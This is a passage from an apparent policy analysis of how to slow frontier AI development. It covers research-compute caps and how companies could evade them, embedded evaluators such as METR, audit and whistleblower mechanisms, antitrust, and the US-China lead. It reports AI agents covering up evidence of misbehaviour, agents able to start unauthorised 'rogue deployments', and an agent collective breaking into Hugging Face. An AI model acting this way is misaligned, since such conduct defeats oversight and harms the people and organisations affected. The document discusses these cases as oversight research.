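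A cap on research computing can be the same amount for every company or a percentage of each company's total computing. An equal amount restricts only the leaders and lets followers catch up, which Calero considers worse for some risks. A percentage restricts every company but favours large ones, because 15% of a very large company's computing may be more than a small rival has in total.

Some research needs so little computing that neither version would stop it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. Nine required almost no computing, in some cases because they carried out the same calculation more efficiently. Under a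 15% cap, a company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the largest known data centre has, could still use 225,000 for research.

This is strong evidence that a cap can't prevent particular discoveries, but weaker evidence about how much a cap would slow research overall. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. That leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing to check that a method still helps in large models, and a company with less computing power can do less of both. The experiments are also getting bigger, and the number of operations they use is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers would adapt to a cap by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones earlier, so the true slowdown could be smaller than the one calculated from the equation.

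### Getting around the budget

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls limits on computing easy to measure and agree to, but "fairly easy to game". The limits have some appeal even to companies, since Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to serving customers. Their effect depends on whether the computing would really leave research.

A company could hide research by recording it as customer use. Much AI research now consists of running models, for instance to write code or to attempt tasks in reinforcement learning, and the chips' activity looks much the same when they serve customers. An auditor can compare the logs with customer accounts, and check that the declared research matches the company's total computing minus what customers used. Epoch AI publishes independent estimates of how much computing the leading developers use, which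 would help to test the declared total. If the audit missed some research, the ceiling on single runs would still limit the largest jobs. Audits could reduce customers' privacy, because auditors may need to read their conversations, and for some customers the company keeps no copies to read.

**Buying AI-generated data.** A company could get around the cap by paying an outside firm to generate training data, even with the company's own model. The work would count as serving a customer, although the results would feed the company's research. Plenty of computing power is in other hands, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data. This would rule out many legitimate suppliers,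 and as people use AI for more of their writing, fewer suppliers could honestly promise that their data contained none. Calero's less drastic rule would count any computing that a company controls or pays for as research if the results benefit the company's research. Auditors would then have to track the company's purchases as well as its chips.

**Training on customer logs.** Serving customers produces millions of conversations, some of which show the model solving hard problems. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to train on them. Dean and Larsen would count the computing used to generate them as capabilities research, which is the 2% in their example. A ban is easier to check, but it would stop a company from using real conversations to correct its model's dangerous mistakes. Counting the computing would allow this, if the log records which conversations were used for training.

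If every company has the same cap, a developer could double its allowance by splitting into two companies. Calero would add together the computing of related companies, so a regulator would have to decide how much shared ownership, staff or code makes two companies related. A percentage cap instead gives developers a reason to merge. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 100 units of computing may use 15 for research, but buying a cloud business with 300 units would raise its allowance to 60. The rule therefore has to define which computing counts toward the total, and exclude computing used for business unrelated to the company's own models.

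A company that knows when the cap will start can generate a stockpile of training data beforehand and use it later. The AI Futures Project calls this one of the biggest pitfalls of a pause, and its proposed ban on training on data from customer service would cover only part of the stockpile. A regulator could count the rest against the company's computing allowance when the company uses it, so data that took 10 units to produce would use up 10 units of the allowance. This requires reliable logs from before the cap. A short notice period would limit stockpiling but leave less time to set up those logs.

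**Safety research that improves capabilities.** The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that the 25% for safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of direct research, doubling the 5% that its plan allows. The plan would make companies publish their safety research, so they would have no reason to hide capabilities work in it, and auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public. But companies wouldn't want to use their best methods in experiments they had to publish, so they might learn less about their real models from the safety research. The Project would allow some redactions, such as code that reveals a model's design, as long as any progress on capabilities became public, which would let foreign developers read about it too.

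As an alternative to publication, the Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much the company would gain from each capabilities insight and adjust the safety minimum accordingly. This would protect secrets and keep the research relevant, but auditors would need to judge the value of unfinished ideas well. Publication seems better while the safety minimum is small and nobody has much experience auditing it.

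### Caps or taxes

A tax on research compute would let a company do as much research as it was willing to pay for. Calero's general rule is that taxes suit harms that grow smoothly with computing, such as social disruption, while caps suit dangers that might appear suddenly, such as loss of control over AI. A cap lets the government set how much research compute companies use without knowing what the limit will cost them, whereas a tax sets the price but leaves it uncertain how much research they will give up.

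Suppose the first 20 units of research compute are untaxed, the next 20 are taxed at 50%, the 20 after that are taxed at 200%, and anything above 60 is illegal. A company that uses 15 units pays no tax, one that uses 40 pays tax equal to the price of 10 units, and one that uses 60 pays tax equal to the price of 50. The last 20 units cost three times their normal price once the tax is included, so a company will use them only if it expects a great deal from the research.

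The tax raises money that a government can spend on safety, and it lets the most valuable projects continue. It also leaves less unused progress to build up, because companies will pay more as research becomes more profitable. But this willingness to pay is also the tax's main weakness as a rate limit. A tax that doubles the price of research compute halves what a given budget can buy, but a company whose compute budget quadruples every year makes up for this in six months. The companies most willing to pay may also be the closest to automating AI research, and those are the most important to slow.

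Calero also considers letting companies trade allowances, as some governments do with carbon emissions. But a unit of computing power is much more dangerous in frontier research than at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it. Trading could let the leading developer buy up everyone else's allowances.

A tax doesn't make enforcement easier either, since the tax office needs the same logs and the same line between safety and capabilities research. A cap is the better main instrument for slowing the arrival of new models, but a regulator could set it at the wrong level and cripple the industry or restrict nobody for years. Adding a rising tax on computing power used just below the cap would help, because the regulator could see from what companies paid to continue their research how much the cap was restricting them.

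## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Waiting periods, research caps and taxes all depend on the company's own records, so someone the company doesn't control has to read them. Most domestic proposals give this job to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such a team and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

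### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly because pooled or government money, which the company says would be better, does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

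On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to meeting these criteria. Accenture is much harder to reconcile with them, and it is backed by far more money, at least $2 billion over five years compared with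 the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes but can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Some redactions in METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

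This is a serious gap for a rate limit. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and those are the figures one would need to check whether a company had kept to a research cap. The public would get the evaluators' verdict without the numbers. A regulator could receive the numbers in confidence, but only a law can guarantee that it would.

### What the White House Accord asks of other companies

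In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House is considering whether to make it so (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

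The companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge requires much less than employee-like access, since a company could meet it by having an auditor visit once a year.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the clearest case of a signatory acting on the pledge. OpenAI let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October. The access was real but brief and limited to one system. Google and Meta had opened internal models to METR earlier in the year, before the accord existed, so that work can't count as compliance. xAI and Nvidia didn't take part in that exercise. As long as the accord is voluntary, no signatory has to prove that it has complied.

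### What METR could see before

The exercise with Google and Meta also included Anthropic and OpenAI, and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), and information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

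The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without readers learning that it had been involved. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement calls. These terms were reasonable for a pilot but would not work for enforcing a limit, because a company that had broken the limit could withdraw.

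Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that older agreements allowed Anthropic to veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

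Deeper access in November revealed more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a rate limit had been tied to that threshold, an outsider with only the public report could easily have missed that it applied.

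METR published this review 113 days after July 15, by which time even a 90-day waiting period would have ended. To enforce a waiting period, evaluators would have to report a suspected breach within days and publish the full write-up later.

METR also conducted what it calls a brief investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Amodei cites it to support his description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. An investigation like this can explain a known incident but can't establish how many others went unnoticed.

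### Finding a breach in the records

Embedded evaluators can compare records that different departments keep for different reasons. One engineer can falsify a job log, but it takes many people to make the log agree with the electricity bill, the finance department's invoices and colleagues' messages.

| Breach | Records to compare | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported training run | Job log, electricity use, chip purchases and rentals | Chips use power for work that the log doesn't explain |
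| Early use of a new model | Usage log, fingerprints of the loaded weights, staff messages | Researchers discuss results from a model that is still in its waiting period |
| Capabilities research recorded as safety work | Job descriptions, code history, project plans | A "safety" project has a target date tied to the next model |

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Its log accounts for 91,000 of them on average, but its electricity use implies that 97,000 are working. If each of the 6,000 missing chips has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40% of that in practice, they could complete a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP in 60 days, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But a discrepancy of 6% is about the error that Dean and Larsen expect in a good audit, so the evaluators couldn't treat it as proof of cheating. They would be more likely to catch a larger run. The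 same chips would need about 16 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a company that wanted to finish much sooner would have to divert many more, which would make the discrepancy larger.

### Too much to read

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Suppose a company's staff hold 100,000 sessions with AI models each day, and six evaluators read 100 each, so that together they read 0.6% of the total. If researchers used a forbidden model ten times a day throughout a 60-day wait, a random sample of this size would include at least one of those sessions 97% of the time. If they used it once a day, the chance would be only 30%. Sampling can therefore catch frequent use, but it will often miss an occasional question, and a researcher might need only one good answer.

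An AI model could read every session, but the company's own model might hide problems with itself or its successor, and sending the transcripts to a rival's model would reveal the company's secrets. An open-weight model run by the evaluators on isolated machines would be less capable but safer. METR warned in October that AI agents had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

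Evaluators also depend on records that the company controls. Managers could delete log entries or discuss a forbidden project only in person. Software that copies each entry to storage the company can't alter would prevent deletion, but nothing comparable exists for conversations.

The evaluators also have no access to the other businesses that the company pays, such as data suppliers, cloud providers and affiliates. They can see the payments, but not what those businesses did with the money. The company could write inspection rights into its contracts, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily. US banking law solves this problem by letting federal regulators examine outside firms that perform services for banks.

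Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk, because thieves can target them instead of the company. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could make METR leave whenever it liked, and that METR's staff know it.

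Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough, so better access alone would not have helped. A rate limit could avoid this by attaching an automatic consequence to a finding. For example, a company would have to pause an unexplained training run until it provided an explanation.

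Supervisors can also come to see things the bank's way, which is known as capture. In a 2009 study of the New York Fed by finance professor David Beim, one manager reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. AI evaluation is especially prone to capture because the field is small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

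Pay adds to the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work to eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would help, but would also make them harder to recruit.

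METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that the company has not completely captured it. But in both its May and November reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, so neither finding required Anthropic to give up a model. A harder test of evaluators' independence will come when they find something that should stop a training run worth billions of dollars.

### Employees who report a breach

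Staff often know things that logs don't record, such as who used which model and why. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips might be the first to notice an unreported run but may not qualify. A law that sets a rate limit should therefore protect anyone who reports a breach, including contractors' staff.

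Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade people who own valuable shares in the company to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. If a company broke a waiting period for 30 days and paid a fine of $1 million a day, a similar scheme would pay the whistleblower $3 million to $9 million.

Tips also help the evaluators narrow their search. If someone reports that a team used a forbidden model last Tuesday, the evaluators may have to read perhaps a few hundred sessions instead of 100,000, which six people can do in a day. Checking the claim against the logs also protects the company from false accusations.

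### Who should design the policing

Karpf objects more broadly that an industry shouldn't design its own oversight. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. If the law copied Anthropic's existing practices, only its rivals would have to change theirs.

The usual reply is that the government can mandate the access, and Amodei asks for this in the November essay, where he lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A mandate would address the complaint that Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, but not Karpf's complaint about who writes the rules, because companies could still lobby for evaluators they choose and pay, and for generous rights to redact.

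Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against the voluntary version and against any law that lets companies appoint and pay their evaluators. It is weaker against the method itself, since a government inspector would also need to work inside the company and see the same logs. Skilled evaluators will be scarce whoever appoints them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

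A 0.5% levy on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure could let a public body pay evaluators whom the company hadn't chosen. At the company's recent rate of spending, nearly $10 billion a quarter, the levy would raise about $200 million a year. Anthropic's planned contribution to the Accenture partnership averages at least that much.

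## One company or country slowing down alone

A limit that only some developers obey puts those developers at a disadvantage, because their competitors keep improving their own models and can take customers and staff from them. AI companies face this problem with each other, and the United States would face it with China if it limited only its own developers.

### What AI companies have promised

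In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers of a November statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cite that decision. Amodei still writes in an essay that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise includes no test or outside judge, so nobody could enforce it. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

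The employees' statement from July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), starts from the same difficulty. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and warns that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the count has since risen to 1,386. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

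The statement calls for governments and companies to have "the option to buy time". It doesn't call for anyone to slow down now, and it sets no pace, trigger or date, so a signatory could keep racing without breaking any promise. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that the idea works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The statement's main effect so far is probably that a company willing to slow down if its rivals do has better evidence that senior people at those rivals feel the same way, though not that they would keep an agreement.

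OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for Congress, and that it now writes safety cases before training runs it expects to "significantly increase capability" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI judges those cases itself, and they don't commit the company to a particular pace.

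In 2026, the industry hadn't yet agreed on what to limit or how to check it, and the government hadn't agreed that a slower pace was desirable, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Leicht adds that if even one major developer refuses to join, "almost as much risk" remains. That is right if the danger comes mainly from whichever model is the most advanced, but if each company adds a separate risk, one company's restraint still helps. At the risk budget's 1% a month per company, going from three companies to two would cut the total risk over 18 months from 42% to 30%.

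### Two versions of the game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A does better by racing even when A is certain that B will slow.

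Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous for the racer too, so a lone racer gets 3 instead of 5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable. A now prefers to slow if B slows but still prefers to race if B races, and the same is true for B.

In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If B slows with probability p, A can expect 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so slowing is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 2 + 3p from racing, which is one more than from slowing, whatever the value of p.

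Several facts decide which game the developers are in:

- **Who bears the danger.** If people lose control of an AI model, the company or country that built it suffers along with everyone else. A model that is merely good at hacking may hurt its owner's rivals more. If a lone racer would get 5 but has a chance q of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing, it can expect 5(1 − q). With the other payoffs held fixed, this falls below 4, and the dilemma ends, once q exceeds 20%.
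- **What it is worth to be first.** A lead of seven weeks, the recent median, is worth much less than one that becomes permanent because the leader's models build their successors faster than anyone can follow.
- **What the slower side loses.** Amodei argues that careful companies attract better recruits, which pushes rivals to copy them, though this works best for a company that is already in front. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, points out that racing also has costs. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

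Each side also has to believe the danger is real. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September proposal "fearmongering". In the Carnegie discussion, Singer attributes this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. He thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until then, one government may see a stag hunt while the other sees a prisoner's dilemma.

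### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together could break US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A customer who proves harm from such an agreement can collect three times the damages. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, such bidding would lead to dangerous work.

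Amodei accepted in September that some forms of coordination would need the government's support, and asked for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether a joint slowdown would break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Publicly praising the same idea doesn't prove an agreement, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about further talks.

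The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leaders to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable. A joint slowdown could preserve the current ranking while saving every participant the cost of competing. As Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was ahead and preparing a stock-market listing when it asked.

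This is a good argument against a broad antitrust exemption, but a much weaker one against a limit set by law. If Congress requires every frontier developer to wait 90 days, companies can comply without agreeing on anything with their rivals. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to private agreements. If lawmakers wanted companies to negotiate, they could allow talks about waiting periods and test results with a regulator present, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and let the permission expire after a year or two.

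### How far ahead the United States is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in raw capabilities by about 4 to 8 months. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

Parrack also describes the research lead as only a few months, but thinks computing power matters more. The United States has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart would do research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore slow down, spend part of its lead on safety and security, and still match China's pace with a fraction of its chips.

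Anthropic likewise describes the democracies' lead in computing as substantial and Chinese models as close behind. The Decoder reports that one analysis cited in Anthropic's policy paper expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2026 ratio of 25 to 1 doesn't contradict Parrack's 9 to 1, because it compares two chipmakers rather than two countries, and Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent computing in foreign data centres. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, so Parrack's estimate is a more useful check on the Project's, although those two estimates agree only roughly.

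Parrack considers the objection that the American computing advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one national project while American companies stayed separate. If China has one unit of computing and five American companies share nine units equally, each company has 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. By Parrack's conversion, each company's research would then be about 1.35 times as fast as China's, instead of 1.9 times.

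All these estimates of the lead are imprecise. A six-month lead is about seven points on the Epoch index, and measurement error alone is about three points either way, or nearly three months of progress. American testers also can't examine models that Chinese companies haven't released.

### How much delay the lead can pay for

Suppose the United States leads China by six months and American restraint doesn't change China's pace. If the United States halts, China catches up in six months. If the United States halves its pace instead, China gains half a month every month and catches up in a year, by which time the United States has given up six months of progress. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period, but the total is still six months.

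The total is larger if American restraint also slows China, and the Project's two estimates imply how much larger. If China needs a year to cover a six-month lead, it must be moving at half its normal pace (a third for a four-month lead, two thirds for an eight-month lead). The last row of the table assumes that halving the American pace slows China half as much as a full halt would.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China catches up | American progress given up by then |
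|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Halted | Half | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 24 months | 12 months |

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fit within either total, since Lifland expects it to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 15% cap on research compute, which might add a year of delay, would use up the whole lead even if China slowed as much as the Project expects. A single company with a seven-week lead can give up only seven weeks of progress before a rival passes it, unless its rivals also depend on copying it.

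### Whether American restraint slows China

The Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but the effect would take time to appear. A developer six months behind can still learn from everything Americans have built in those six months. It runs out of things to copy, and has to make more of its own discoveries, only as it gets close.

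The effect also depends on what the United States limits. A rule that delays training or release also delays when anyone can distil the next model. A waiting period on internal use doesn't delay distillation, at least at first, because the company is allowed to sell the model immediately and Chinese developers could get access through resellers or false accounts. An American waiting period would therefore work better alongside strict checks on who buys access.

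Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or copying algorithms. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that American companies can't yet keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it right after they do. Slowing down while improving security as fast as possible could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. This argument supports slowing down only if companies use the time to improve security.

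Open-weight models weaken the case for acting alone. If the United States slowed down, anyone could still download Chinese models, so the minimum level of capability available to everyone would keep rising. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers see such models closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond any government's control. Foreign developers can also distil American open-weight models by running them on their own chips, without having to evade account checks.

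American companies have not settled their position on open weights. Some of the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" had publicly supported open weights days before it appeared. The programmer Willison noted that Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter. Anthropic called for action against industrial-scale distillation but denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. A company can support both slowing down and open weights, but a country that slows its closed models while letting others publish comparable open ones gives up some of its lead without slowing the spread of those capabilities.

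### Moving research abroad

A company could avoid a national limit by training its models in a country without one. Its staff wouldn't have to move, since engineers in California can run a training job in a foreign data centre. Chinese developers already use foreign data centres this way.

A law that covers everything a company and its affiliates do, wherever the chips are, can stop the company from avoiding the limit by training models abroad. To escape the law, the company would have to move its whole business, including its owners and senior researchers. If the law also covered anyone selling to American customers, a company that left would have a much smaller market. The government could add export controls to make it harder for that company to buy American chips.

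A company is probably more likely to try to leave the longer it expects the limit to last. Building a large data centre takes longer than a 90-day wait, and moving would delay the next model. A research cap likely to last ten years would be a much stronger reason to leave. Individual researchers can leave more easily than companies, and they take their knowledge with them. If several allied countries shared the limit, companies and researchers would have fewer places to go.

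### Promises that lapse when a rival defects

A developer can reduce the risk of slowing down alone by promising to slow down only while its rivals do. Suppose A and B play the first game above, the prisoner's dilemma, once a quarter for ten quarters. If A slows no matter what, B does better by racing throughout, which gets it 50, than by slowing, which gets it 40. If A instead slows until it sees B race, and then races in every remaining quarter, B gets only 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 by racing throughout and still gets 40 by slowing. This strategy also protects A against a B that always races, because A gets 19 instead of the 10 it would get by slowing throughout.

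The threat works only if A notices in time. If A takes n quarters to detect that B is racing, B gets 5n + 2(10 − n) = 20 + 3n, which exceeds 40 when n is seven or more. A has even less time if two quarters of secret racing would give B a permanent advantage, because A could then no longer punish it. The promise also weakens if both sides know which quarter will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by racing in that quarter, so neither has a reason to hold back in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Nobody knows when the AI race will end, which helps, but a company that believes it is one model away from winning may act as if it knew.

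The AI Futures Project expects that companies could reduce their risks step by step in this way once they all trusted the same risk assessments. It also calls the arrangement very fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing.

A better promise would loosen gradually. For example, a company could keep a 90-day waiting period while its main rivals did the same, and cut it to Anthropic's current 14 days if an outside evaluator confirmed that a rival had used two new models early. Requiring two breaches reduces the chance that a false alarm ends the longer wait. The company also has to specify which rivals count. If any developer's refusal releases everyone, a weak company with nothing to lose can end the slowdown, so it makes sense to count only developers whose best model is within, say, five points of the leader on the Epoch index.

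Competition law is another obstacle, because a company's public offer to slow down if a rival does may look like an invitation to collude. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, for signalling on a call with investors that it would end a price war if its competitor cooperated. A government can make such an offer without this problem by writing the conditions into its own law.

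The Project suggests that the United States do roughly this with China. The United States would tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar rules, relax it if China accelerated, and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But resuming takes time. If companies needed three months to restart large training runs, the government would have to decide while the US lead was still well over three months, using estimates of the lead that could be wrong by about that much.

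### Affordable, insufficient or a gift

Amodei believes the United States can slow down somewhat without a deal. In Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the country has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of holding China back. To that end, Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to AI chips. The estimates above support his view for a slowdown of a few months, but not for the full "extra year or two" he hopes for, unless American restraint or tighter export controls also slow China a great deal.

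Lifland thinks the United States can spare a few months, but that this is nowhere near enough, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown can gain at most about a year, while an international one could gain decades. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. Under this plan, if China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, and better estimates of China's progress won't settle it.

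Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view, that slowing down hands China the lead, and sides with President Trump's instincts. If the lead is four months and China's progress owes little to American models, even a modest slowdown could use up most of that lead. But the claim is too strong as a general rule. By Lifland's forecast, a country that waits two weeks loses about a month, and it can recover from that if it has nine times its rival's computing power. Leavy also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma without showing that the winner would be safe from its own models.

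Leicht doubts that the China argument will hold American politicians back for much longer. In September, he expected little from Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. By November, he thought both might soon be willing to restrain AI progress "deal with China or not", because the American lead is large and events are moving fast. He also suggests that supporters of rapid AI development should welcome a speed limit, since the alternative may be a harsher crackdown after something goes wrong.

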